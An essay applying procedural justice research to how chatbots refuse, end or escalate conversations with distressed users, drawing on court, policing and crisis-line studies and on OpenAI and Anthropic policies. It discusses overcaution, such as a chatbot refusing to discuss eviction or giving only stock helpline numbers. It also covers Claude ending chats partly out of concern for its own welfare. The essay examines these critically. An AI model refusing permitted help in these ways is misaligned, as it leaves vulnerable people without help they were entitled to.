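# Refusing or Ending a Conversation with a Distressed Chatbot User: What Procedural Justice Research Shows

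## Refusing, ending and escalating: what the words mean and what procedural justice is

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude turn down some requests, including some from people in acute distress. Suppose a woman who has lost her job and is behind on the rent asks a chatbot how long a landlord must wait before evicting a tenant. A few messages later, she asks how many of her tablets it would take to kill her. Neither company wants its chatbot to answer the second question, but there are many ways of not answering, and they leave her in quite different positions.

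Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority makes and delivers a decision, as distinct from what it decides. Researchers have long studied what difference it makes how courts, police, psychiatric hospitals and social media moderators say no to people. It is an open question whether their findings hold for a machine, and the answer depends partly on what the machine does.

The woman is a distressed user, meaning someone whose messages show acute emotional pain, crisis or a risk of self-harm. The term "vulnerable" also includes people at higher risk who give no sign of it.

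### What a chatbot can do

In a refusal, the chatbot declines the request but keeps the conversation open, so the user loses only the number she asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a sample reply to someone who asks for painless ways to commit suicide. The reply declines in half a sentence, gives the number of the US crisis line, 988, and closes with an offer to listen. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. Their definition covers any failure to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect, including a smooth change of subject.

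*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals by their language. It separates the "no" itself from the language that accompanies it, such as expressions of concern, an explanatory lead-in, an offer to change the topic or a statement that the request was wrong. Two refusals can withhold the same thing but differ in all of this accompanying language, which is what most of the relevant procedural justice research can inform.

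Partial help answers the safe part of a request and withholds the rest. OpenAI trains its models to do this and calls it "safe completion", which *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes as sometimes "giving a partial or high-level answer instead of detail that could be unsafe". The woman learns how eviction works but not the dose, which is more than she would get from a refusal. If the chatbot doesn't say that it left something out, though, she may not know that anything is missing.

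Ending a conversation stops the user from sending anything more in it, so she loses the listener as well as the answer. She may still be able to use the service. When Claude ends a chat, for example, Anthropic lets the user open a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Banning her account is a separate and much more severe measure.

Referral means giving her the details of a person or service and leaving her to make contact. Referral alone takes nothing away from her. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that ignoring the suggested resources does not affect their account and that the company does not send their conversations to helplines.

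In escalation, the system or the company decides to bring in another person, such as a human reviewer, a trusted contact or the emergency services, and the woman loses control over who knows about her distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult can name a friend in advance. If automated monitoring and then trained staff detect a serious risk of self-harm, the company sends the friend a short notice without a transcript. The woman keeps some choice because she picked the friend, but she would have very little if police came to her door unasked. She might then feel what psychiatric researchers call perceived coercion, a person's sense of having had no choice or influence over what others did to them.

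These acts mix freely. OpenAI's sample reply is a refusal and a referral in one message.

### Who is refusing

The refusal may come from the model itself. Anthropic shapes Claude's replies with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model in training for answers the company considers appropriate. OpenAI covers this kind of behaviour in its *Model Spec*, writing that in conversations about mental health, the model "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also reserves the right to block requests at the system level, but it places such blocks outside the document's scope, so the rule applies only to the model and not to the rest of the product.

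Separate safety filters run alongside the model. These are usually classifiers, small AI models that scan conversations for particular content. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the main model's safety training. Anthropic uses one to show a banner of crisis resources. According to its help page, the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly".

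In autumn 2025 OpenAI also began testing a router that switches emotional or sensitive messages to another model. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Users otherwise seem to get little notice. According to company help text quoted in a post on OpenAI's own forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a note under the reply "sometimes" shows that a different model answered. The Decoder, a technology news site, therefore seems to have overstated slightly when it reported that users got no notice.

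Claude can end a chat using a product feature that stops the chat from accepting new messages. Company staff can take further action later. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read flagged conversations, disable accounts, hear appeals and notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to other people. Anthropic has internal procedures for safety concerns that users or third parties raise.

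Users see all of this in one window, and regular users guess at what is behind it. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues described how "suddenly the safety model pops up", and thought outright refusals looked different from the main system and "corporate". Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users, so their study cannot show how common such guesses are or how often they are right. The guesses still matter for fairness, because if a classifier blocked the reply, a user who pleads with the model is appealing to a system that didn't block it. The reason may also lie outside the current conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" of earlier chats that can make the model more cautious in a new one.

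### What makes a process fair

Researchers began studying procedural justice in the 1970s with mock legal disputes, and they have since settled on four parts to the concept. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* (Tomlin, Markham and colleagues, 2023) reviews these parts for psychiatric services.

Voice is the chance to give one's side and have it considered, whether or not it changes the decision. SMGI's *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from a Yale Law School initiative on social media governance, points out that an appeal button with no text box gives nobody a voice. Tomlin and colleagues add that people who speak up and are not taken seriously may trust the authority less, a "frustration effect". So a chatbot that asks the woman what happened tonight, then repeats the helpline number regardless of her answer, may do worse than one that never asked.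 Companies' published practice on asking varies. OpenAI forbids its models to ask about intent as a way of deciding whether to comply with requests that might be illicit. Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm check whether Claude asks clarifying questions.

Neutrality means deciding by consistent rules and facts, without bias. A neutral rule can still give different answers to the same question. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope, and the approved reply expresses concern and does not say where to buy it. A user who was renovating a boat would presumably be told. Both answers follow the same rule, but a user who saw only the answers could easily think the rule was inconsistent.

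Respect means treating the person with courtesy and as someone whose dignity and rights count. Trustworthy motives are signs that the authority is sincere and cares about the person's good. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) call this last element "trust in benevolence". They suggest that people care about all these elements because they often see an authority as representing the whole group or society, and so take its treatment of them as a sign of where they stand with everyone else.

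Explanation means giving the person affected by a decision a true and understandable reason for it. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify it. SMGI puts the account of how a decision came about under neutrality, and the purpose of the rule under motives. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, groups explaining with voice and impartiality as "quality of decision-making". *To Be Fair* (2017), on procedural justice in the legal system, lists understanding of the process as a separate element, and Tomlin and colleagues mention "information" as a possible addition to the four. There is a practical case for keeping explanation separate, because a chatbot can be warm without giving a reason, or give an accurate reason coldly, and a designer needs to know whether the warmth or the reason helped.

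According to the theory, all of this increases legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be followed. People who see an authority as legitimate should then be more willing to go along with it.

### Fair treatment and getting what you want

Outcome favourability is how far the person got what they wanted. In one case that Tang and colleagues gave clinicians, a user who was furious about an online quarrel asked ChatGPT to write an angry letter. The invented replies below show how the two can differ.

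| | He gets the letter | He does not get the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair process** | The chatbot asks what happened, takes in the answer and writes the letter. | The chatbot asks what happened, says it won't write abuse and why, and offers to help with a calmer reply. |
| **Unfair process** | The chatbot tells him he is being childish, then writes the letter. | The chatbot replies that it can't help with that. |

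The right-hand column, where the answer is "no" both times, is the most interesting. According to *To Be Fair*, people prefer to win, but they accept losing more readily when the authority treats them fairly.

The table does not show whether the decision was right. "Favourable" means only that the person wanted the outcome. For the woman with the tablets, the favourable outcome is an answer that could kill her, and a fair process would not make that outcome good.

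### How researchers measure it

Procedural justice researchers mostly measure perception. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, defines procedural justice as the study of people's "subjective evaluations" of procedures, so the standard instrument is a questionnaire. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* used an early and influential one, analysing telephone interviews from 1984 with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Interviewers asked how much opportunity people had to present their case before the authorities decided, whether race, sex or age had influenced their treatment, whether officials had been polite and how hard officials had tried to be fair. Separate questions covered the outcome: whether the police solved the problem, issued a citation or made an arrest, or whether the person won in court.

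Favourable outcomes were only loosely correlated with higher ratings of fairness. The average correlation was .34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and Tyler concluded that people were making a distinct judgment about fairness. Ratings of a fair result and of a fair process were much more strongly correlated, at .61. That is some reason to think neither score measures only one thing, and Tomlin and colleagues note that critics still doubt how well such scales capture the concept.

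Researchers can instead look at what people do afterwards, which is firmer evidence than a rating. SMGI describes a study of Twitter users that matched their survey answers to their rule-breaking in the six months before and the three months after. There is no obvious equivalent for chatbots, because a user who accepts a refusal and one who gives up in despair may both stop typing.

A survey might find that users who felt fairly treated were also more likely to accept a refusal. Considerate treatment may have made the refusal easier to accept. Users who already trusted the company may have read the same words more kindly, which Trinkner discusses as "reverse causality". Or some users may have been less desperate, which made them both more generous in their ratings and more willing to accept a refusal. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

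Much of the literature has this weakness. In *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) observe that researchers have often read such correlations as proof of cause. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) dispute that research has plausibly shown that fair treatment by police makes people obey the law, though they still value fair treatment for its own sake. *The limits of procedural justice* acknowledges that three decades of work tie perceived fairness to legitimacy, but finds little evidence that deliberate efforts at fair policing would substantially improve cooperation. Surveying the same people twice helps somewhat. Tomlin and colleagues cite a study in which prisoners' sense of fair treatment three weeks into custody predicted their psychological burden at three months. This shows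 which was measured first, but a hidden third factor could still explain both, so randomly assigning people to different treatment is a better test of cause.

### How a chatbot differs from a judge

Even an effect proven in a courtroom might not apply to a chatbot conversation, because a chatbot lacks a judge's power to fine or imprison people. It has no legal power over its user, who can close the tab and ask a different chatbot. Escalation is the exception, because the company can start a process that the user cannot stop. Much of the police research is also about compliance, and it is not obvious what complying with a refusal would mean. Perhaps it would mean not looking for the information elsewhere, or ringing the helpline.

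A chatbot is also automated, and SMGI reports that people on social media often feel disrespected when they believe that only a computer has looked at their case. But one user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he did not have to wonder what somebody else would think of him, so automation may help as well as harm. Automation is a harder problem for Lind, Tyler and Huo's account, in which fair treatment matters because it shows people their standing in a group. It is unclear what courtesy from a machine shows them. A rebuff from a machine may still carry meaning, since a clinician in Tang and colleagues' study expected a hopeless person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

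Chatbots are run by private companies that want to keep customers and avoid lawsuits. A user can reasonably wonder whether the helpline number is there for her sake or the company's, which makes trustworthy motives hard to show. The company also writes its own rules and decides what appeal to allow. It cannot always explain itself in full, because a detailed policy against giving out dangerous information may contain that information, as OpenAI notes in the *Model Spec*.

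Finally, the user may be in crisis. Most people in Tyler's survey were describing a past encounter, with time to think it over. A suicidal user may not take in a reason at all, and her survival matters far more than whether she accepts the decision. Research on psychiatric admission covers people in the most similar state of mind, but it is a poor comparison for power because hospitals, unlike chatbots, can hold people against their will.

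Four views of what the chatbot should do build on these ideas. The first is that a fair, explained refusal benefits people even when nothing will change it. The second gives priority to staying in the conversation, and the third defends ending it in some cases. The fourth is a worry about the whole approach, which is that courtesy can make people more willing to accept a bad decision.

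## The case for fair process when the answer is no

Judges have to convict some defendants, and police officers have to write some tickets, so neither can win people over simply by giving them what they want. A chatbot that won't name a lethal dose is in a similar position. People who put fair process first argue that when the answer has to be no, its delivery can still be improved, perhaps with only a few sentences. They also make the bolder claim that people who lose care at least as much about how the authority treated them as about losing.

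### Having a say without having the decision

The bolder claim goes back to the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who staged trials in the laboratory in the early 1970s and published the results in a 1975 book. They divided control over a dispute into decision control and process control. Lea and Walker (1979), in *Efficient Procedure*, describe decision control as a participant's power to settle the outcome alone. Process control is power over how the parties frame the dispute and bring out the information. Two neighbours haggling over a fence share both kinds. Under an autocratic procedure, an outsider holds both. In an American trial, the judge or jury decides, but the two sides gather and present the evidence.

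In one experiment, students played people accused of business espionage. According to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book, the experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and some that they were innocent, and left others unsure. Each then went through either an American-style "adversary" trial or an "inquisitorial" one, loosely based on European courts, and heard a verdict. Both the accused and the onlookers favoured the adversary trial. In another study, French and German students also favoured it, though their own countries' courts work differently.

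A later experiment came closer to the position of someone facing a refusal. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes 111 male undergraduates who believed they faced a real charge of wrongdoing and knew they were innocent. The researchers varied both the type of trial and the verdict. Students rated the verdict as fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased after an adversary trial, although someone else decided it in both types of trial.

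According to Bobocel and Gosse in *Procedural Justice*, researchers have repeatedly found that a chance to give input makes people more likely to see a procedure as fair and to accept the outcome, even an unwelcome one. The psychologist Robert Folger renamed process control "voice" in 1977, and researchers still use that term.

People may not want to make the decision themselves. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure*, summarise earlier experiments from the same research programme in which respondents consistently preferred an outsider to control the decision. If that holds for chatbots, a user might accept the chatbot making the final decision as long as she can give her side first. Diamond and Zeisel would have been wary of this inference, because the experiments they reviewed on this point had rules against compromise, which is how most real disputes end.

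Their larger complaint was that the inquisitorial trial was a parody, because the judge learned things only by questioning the parties and stopped when he thought he had heard enough. This seriously weakens the case that American courts are better than European ones, but it matters less here because the parody resembles a safety filter that blocks a message before the user can add anything. Their other objection, that college students may not respond as other adults do, is harder to answer. The students were playing a part or facing an invented charge, and presumably few were in crisis.

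### What people count as fair

In 1980 the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure. He was mostly speculating, as Bobocel and Gosse point out, but Tyler later tested versions of the criteria in his Chicago survey of people who had dealt with the police or the courts. The weights in the table show how strongly each criterion was associated with people's ratings of the procedure after Tyler controlled for the others. A weight of zero means there was no remaining association.

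| Leventhal's criterion | What it requires | Weight in Tyler's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or preconceptions in the decision | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | 0.17 |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a wrong decision | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | 0.17 |
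| Ethicality | A procedure that fits people's moral standards | 0.21 |

Tyler measured ethicality by asking whether officials had been polite and had shown concern for people's rights. How hard the authorities had tried to be fair (0.30) and whether they had been honest (0.23) had the largest weights, though Leventhal did not list either separately. Consistency hardly mattered, although four earlier studies had ranked it first. Tyler thought this was because people compare cases mainly in disputes between two sides. Most of his respondents had not been in such a dispute, and a user who asks a chatbot for something isn't in one either.

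The result about effort is the most useful for refusals, because people who got a bad outcome gave more weight to the officials' effort, and so to their motives, than people who got a good outcome did.

In Tyler's survey, judgments of fairness explained about 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction and in their opinions of the authorities, beyond what their results and expectations explained. Results and expectations explained only about 1% beyond what fairness explained. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of process, because "fairness" here includes the fairness of the result. When Tyler separated the two, fair process had nearly twice the weight of a fair result in people's opinions of the authorities, but a fair result had more weight in their satisfaction with what they got.

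Tyler (1984) had already found much the same pattern in *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*. He drew on interviews with 121 traffic and misdemeanour defendants in Evanston, Illinois, more than half of whom had received a fine, probation or a suspended jail sentence. Once he accounted for perceived fairness, the result of the case explained nothing more about their opinion of the judge or the court. But defendants who did well, or better than they had expected, also tended to rate the trial as fairer, so the fairness ratings included part of the effect of winning.

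The stakes in Evanston were low. Most of the fines were $30 or less, and defendants who went straight to jail were not interviewed. Tyler mentions an earlier study by Heinz in which defendants who faced heavier sentences were more inclined to judge the trial by its result. The Evanston data showed a similar difference, but it was too small to rule out chance. If Heinz was right, research on petty offenders overstates what considerate treatment can do for people who care intensely about the answer, as a suicidal user may.

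Workplace research comes closer to an ordinary refused request. Bobocel and Gosse describe a study in which Bies and Shapiro asked MBA students to recall a boss refusing a request of theirs. The better the students thought the boss's explanation was, the fairer they judged the boss and the less anger and resentment they reported. Angry people may remember any explanation as a bad one, but in a companion study the researchers controlled who got an explanation. Students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and the half who also read an excuse for it judged the manager to be fairer.

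People don't seem to expect their treatment to matter to them as much as it does. *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution* (Tyler, Huo and Lind, 1999) reports four studies in which people chose procedures based on the result they hoped for but later judged them by how they had been treated. In the first study, 774 students in California, Hong Kong and Germany rated ways of handling an imaginary quarrel and then described a real one. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that asks users in advance what they want will hear a lot about getting answers and not enough about how they want to be treated.

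### Two explanations, and a man who is ashamed

Thibaut and Walker's explanation for all this, which Leventhal shared, was instrumental: people want a say because it improves their chances of a good result. In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the relational account, in which people infer from how an authority treats them whether they count in the group, and this affects their sense of their own worth. Lind and Tyler expected both motives to operate at once, and some of the early experiments seem to fit that. In one that LaTour and colleagues describe, students with the weaker evidence were more eager than the others to limit the outsider's control, as self-interest would suggest, but students in every position ranked the adversary trial first.

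The two accounts differ when the person is lonely or ashamed. For example, suppose a man has gambled away his family's savings and told only a chatbot. He asks it to forge a letter from the bank to show his wife, and it declines.

On the instrumental account, a hearing is valuable to him only if it could change the answer or get him something else he wants, such as help with telling her. If the chatbot will never forge the letter and has nothing else to offer, inviting him to explain himself is useless, and he will probably resent it when he realizes this. His shame matters only if it makes the outcome more important to him.

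On the relational account, his shame is central because it should make the manner of a refusal matter more to him than to someone sure of his place in the world. He already suspects that he is worthless, and he will look for confirmation in the chatbot's reply, which a curt refusal provides. A refusal that responds to what he told the chatbot and treats him as someone worth helping does him some good, even though he gets no letter.

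Some evidence supports this last prediction. An abstract reprinted in *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2018) describes two experiments in which fair treatment and perceived legitimacy were more closely linked among people who were unsure of their standing in a group. But Lilly and Wipawayangkool (2017), in *When Fair Procedures Don't Work*, propose that a threat to the self may help explain why people sometimes call a decision unfair when the process was fair by ordinary standards. The gambler could easily react this way, because clearly explaining why he can't have the letter also means telling him that he asked for a forgery.

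The instrumental account applies more easily to a machine because it requires only that what the user types can affect the outcome, not that the user cares what the chatbot thinks of him. One way to separate the accounts is to run experiments that let people give their views after the decision is fixed, though these also show how an authority could placate people by letting them speak.

### Patients, judges and court-ordered treatment

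In a civil commitment hearing, a court decides whether to order someone into psychiatric treatment against their will. Tyler (1992) applied procedural justice to these hearings in *The Psychological Consequences of Judicial Procedures*. He suggested that patients might accept an order more easily, and then do better in treatment, if they could take part in the hearing and the court treated them with dignity and earned their trust.

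Cascardi, Poythress and Hall (2000), in *Procedural justice in the context of civil commitment*, tested the first step of this argument, whether patients under civil commitment notice fair treatment at all. They showed such patients videotapes of mock hearings that varied in fairness. The patients were sensitive to the difference, and the researchers thought it likely to influence their attitude to psychiatric care. The study offers little evidence of how patients would react to losing their own hearing, because they had nothing at stake in the staged ones. A better attitude to care also doesn't necessarily mean faster recovery.

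A critique of Tyler's argument, also titled *Procedural justice in the context of civil commitment*, points to characteristics of people facing commitment that might change how they respond to fair procedure. It also emphasises the committing psychiatrist's role at the hearing. A patient could find the judge fair and still feel betrayed by the doctor.

*Mental Health Court and Assisted Outpatient Treatment* (Munetz, Ritter and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of people who had been through real proceedings. The researchers interviewed 35 graduates of a mental health court, a criminal court programme that supervises treatment, and 17 people formerly under court-ordered outpatient treatment. The graduates reported less coercion and more procedural justice in their dealings with the judge than the outpatient group did. They also felt more respected and had warmer feelings about the programme.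 The two groups did not differ significantly in how fair they thought their case managers had been.

The pattern fits the theory, but the study is weak evidence for it. People weren't randomly assigned to the two programmes, so the groups may already have differed. Defendants usually agree to enter a mental health court, often to avoid a worse sentence, and that choice alone could make the programme feel less coercive. All 35 had graduated, so the sample excludes anyone who dropped out or was expelled. With only 17 people in one group, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in how the case managers behaved.

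Tomlin and colleagues mention other studies of drug and mental health courts that link a sense of fair treatment to better attendance at treatment sessions, lower rates of depression and less reoffending. The link with depression calls for caution in applying this research to distressed users. Fair treatment may improve people's mood, but depressed people may also judge the same treatment as less fair. Studies of psychiatric hospital admission have the same problem.

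### The evidence from 123 policing studies

By far the largest body of evidence is about the police, and it shows that the link between perceived fairness and legitimacy is not limited to Chicago in 1984. A 2023 meta-analysis combined the results of 123 studies covering 200,966 people. The average correlation between seeing the police as fair and seeing them as legitimate was 0.41, so about a sixth of the variation in one goes with variation in the other. Leaving out the most influential samples lowered the correlation only to 0.40.

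Pooling many correlations gives a more precise estimate of the association, but it can't show which variable came first. The researchers who pooled them acknowledge that theorists assume the causal order and very rarely test it. Randomised police trials are a much better guide to cause.

The pooled results give the relational account limited support. In the 19 samples that measured the necessary variables, people who felt fairly treated identified more strongly with the police or the community the police represent, and those who identified more strongly saw the police as more legitimate. But identification accounted for only about 15% of the total link between fairness and legitimacy. In a smaller set of 11 samples, the effect of fair treatment did not differ significantly with how strongly people identified. Since belonging explains so little of the effect even for police, who visibly represent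 a community, it would be risky to base a chatbot's refusals on that explanation alone.

### What this asks of a chatbot

On this view, the chatbot should first respond to everything the woman who asked about her tablets has told it, including the rent. It should say plainly that it won't give her a number and give the real reason, which is that she might use the number to kill herself. "I can't help with that" explains nothing, and a vague mention of policy explains little more. Tyler's respondents put a lot of weight on honesty.

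Then it should ask what has happened tonight and let the answer affect what comes next. This can satisfy both accounts of voice. Her answer won't get her the dose, but it can influence everything else, including whether the conversation turns to the eviction, a friend who lives nearby or the crisis line. A reply specific to her also gives her some evidence of effort, more than a warm sentence that could have gone to anyone.

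Leventhal's criteria also require a way to correct mistakes, so a system that has misread somebody, such as a crime novelist, should offer one. Classifiers make mistakes, and that is a better argument for this requirement than Tyler's survey, which gives only shaky evidence of how much people value it. In the survey, knowing where to complain had almost no correlation with perceived fairness until Tyler controlled for the other criteria.

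Companies have their own reason to care about fair process. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, who studied how decision-makers communicate, argued in 1986 that people hold rudeness against an organisation's procedures only when they blame the organisation and not just the individual. A customer can put a clerk's rudeness down to a bad day, but a chatbot's cold reply is harder to excuse that way because the company built the chatbot.

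The view doesn't supply a rule for when to refuse. In the 1980 experiment, the researchers set the verdict and the quality of the trial separately, which let them measure the effect of the procedure but means the results have no bearing on which verdict was right. Leventhal's accuracy criterion comes closest because it requires good information before a decision, but it doesn't specify how much risk of harm justifies a refusal. Suppose the chatbot also refused to discuss eviction because the woman was distressed. It could do so honestly and kindly, after asking her what was wrong, and she still wouldn't know how long she had before the landlord could evict her.

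## The case for staying in the conversation

A chatbot can ask the woman with the tablets what happened tonight, and act on her answer, only while the conversation is open. Some people therefore conclude that keeping it open should come before almost everything else. They think a chatbot can refuse requests as often as it has to, but should never end a conversation with someone who might be at risk.

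OpenAI's rule that its models should never quit a conversation about mental health is close to this position. Anthropic has let Claude end some chats, but not those with people in danger. Crisis lines have dealt with the same problem for decades, and their practice differs from both.

### What a closed conversation costs

The woman may have told only the chatbot about her plan. Closing the chat could also make her feel abandoned, and a clinician in Tang and colleagues' study feared that even a refusal could have that effect.

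*Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, makes the related argument that a reply can look safe inside the chat while increasing the danger outside it. Someone who gets only prohibitions and stock helpline numbers may learn "I cannot talk about this here" and carry on alone. The post offers no data, but if it is right about refusals, the argument should apply even more strongly to a closed chat, because the user can no longer talk there at all.

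Staying in the conversation also lets the chatbot refer the user to help more than once. Someone who ignores a crisis line's number at first might call it after an hour of talking about her eviction, if the chatbot is still there to mention it again. The chatbot may also learn that she is at more or less risk than it thought.

Wrongly ending a chat can also do more harm than wrongly continuing one. Suppose, to invent a figure, that ten in every thousand people who abuse a chatbot are in real danger. A company that closes all thousand chats avoids 990 pointless conversations but cuts off ten people who needed one. If it continues them all, it pays for some extra computing. This argument holds only if staying helps those ten people, or at least doesn't harm them.

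### Anthropic's chat-ending feature

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end chats in its consumer apps, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare rather than for users. Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude has any moral status, but it takes the possibility seriously enough to look for easy precautions, such as letting Claude leave abusive conversations. In tests before Opus 4's release, Anthropic observed "a pattern of apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. The model also tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it to. Both mostly happened when users persisted after repeated refusals.

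If a user keeps asking for help with a terrorist attack, Claude must first refuse and try to steer the conversation towards something useful. It may end the chat only as a last resort, after several attempts have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. A user can also ask Claude to end the chat. In Anthropic's example, Claude explains that no more messages will be possible and asks for confirmation. Anthropic directs Claude never to end a chat when users "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others".

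When Claude ends a chat, the user sees a notice saying so. The user can start a new chat, edit an earlier message, or send feedback, and other conversations on the account are unaffected. Anthropic kept the editing option so people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them.

The exception should cover the woman with the tablets, since "might be" requires little evidence, although "imminent" narrows the rule. But it may not protect the gambler who wants a forged bank letter, however desperate he is, if he asks a tenth time, swears at Claude and says nothing about hurting himself. He would probably have to try hard to get cut off, because Anthropic describes endings as extreme edge cases. When a reporter tried to provoke one for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting.

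If Claude ended the conversation, the gambler could read in Anthropic's announcement that the company built the feature mainly for Claude's sake. He is already looking for signs that he doesn't count, and this would seem like one.

It is unclear whether current Claude models can still end chats. In October 2026, Anthropic's announcement still listed only Opus 4 and 4.1. When Willison asked Opus 4.7 to list its tools in April, the list included none for ending chats (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). That list could be incomplete, and Anthropic doesn't publish the tool descriptions. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the 9 November system prompt for a current model, doesn't mention Claude ending chats either. The written exception for people at risk therefore remains, but it may apply to a feature that newer models lack.

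The November prompt says that when users want to leave, Claude should respect that and not ask them to stay or try to get another message out of them. The case for staying is about who ends the conversation, so it gives a chatbot no reason to press a user to continue.

### What the companies ask of a model that stays

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, the model should acknowledge the feeling and steer them towards help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes ChatGPT as a possible "supportive space" where it can help people work through their feelings and guide them to friends, family or a professional. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* promises teenagers stronger guardrails and encouragement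 to find trusted support offline, and says the model should urge them to contact emergency services or crisis resources if the risk is imminent.

One of OpenAI's measures works slightly against staying in the conversation. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break. That is sensible for someone who has lost track of time, but in the middle of a crisis the woman might take it as a polite way of ending the conversation.

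Anthropic's instructions are more detailed. Under the November prompt, Claude should put a distressed person's wellbeing ahead of the task, "because a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". If someone mentions distress and asks about medications or bridges, Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, adds that if crisis services have treated someone badly, Claude should accept that the encounter went badly without agreeing that the next one will too, and should still offer resources.

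Some rules limit how much Claude can help by staying. Both prompts forbid Claude to name a method of suicide while discussing safety, even to tell the person what to put out of reach, because the mention might trigger them. Read literally, the rule would stop Claude from suggesting that the woman give her tablets to a neighbour, even though she mentioned them first.

A chatbot could also stay in a conversation but only repeat the helpline number. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the values it trains Claude to have, warn against a blanket rule of recommending professional help whenever emotions come up. They worry that a model trained on such a rule would conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about meeting the person's needs. They want Claude to give emotional support itself, while showing that it cares about the person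 having other support too. They also want it to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. The case for staying depends on this condition, because a company that profits from use has its own reasons to keep people talking.

### How crisis lines stay, and how they hang up

The 988 line is a network of independent centres that answer calls, texts and chats, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health runs it for SAMHSA, the federal mental health agency. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to practise "active engagement" with everyone who contacts the line, which broadly means connecting with people well enough that they help to keep themselves safe.

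A counsellor who is thinking of ending an abusive call has to ask whether anyone is in danger. 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020, updated 2024) suggests wording such as "Are you currently having any thoughts of suicide?" Counsellors also learn to distinguish abuse from anger. They should let a shouting caller explain why they rang and avoid telling them to calm down. People may become less hostile once they feel heard, which fits the research on voice.

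Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach to asking. Under the November prompt, Claude should avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a crisis, and should express its concern and offer resources instead. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such line. The restriction may be reasonable, since a chatbot can't do as much with the answers as a counsellor can. But it makes the exception in the chat-ending feature harder to apply. A counsellor asks about suicide before hanging up, while a model following both rules would have to guess the answer from what the user had already said.

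If the abuse continues and the caller is not in danger, the counsellor explains what the line can offer, warns that the call will end unless they can talk productively, and then ends it firmly. The counsellor also invites prank callers to ring again if they ever need help, because "a prank contact today might be tomorrow's crisis contact". A supervisor may ring a repeatedly abusive caller back to discuss what is going on.

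SAMHSA and Vibrant don't let centres block or ban anyone. KRPS's *Crisis hotlines are being targeted for sexually harassing phone calls* (2024) describes how one operator, Path, comes as close to blocking as the rules permit. Path can put a number on a list for 24 hours and transfer its calls to a recorded message, but a counsellor must first check each time whether the caller is at risk. Under the 988 guidance, such a recording should tell callers to ring 911 in an emergency, so they still hear where to get help after a centre stops talking to them.

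The rule can make it hard for counsellors to end abusive calls. Lily Lantz, who has answered crisis calls, told the station that callers who were masturbating would say they were suicidal, which trapped her on the line. NPR reports that six former counsellors in Colorado are suing their crisis centre, alleging that it made disconnecting from abusive callers too complicated. The centre denies this.

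People who call crisis lines very often take up time that others need. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a practice guide for crisis lines, cites an Australian study in which frequent callers accounted for 60.1% of all contacts. Some researchers define a frequent caller as anyone who makes 20 or more contacts a month. Frequent callers are more likely to be suicidal than other callers, and LifeLine International considers "punitive denial of service" ineffective and possibly harmful.

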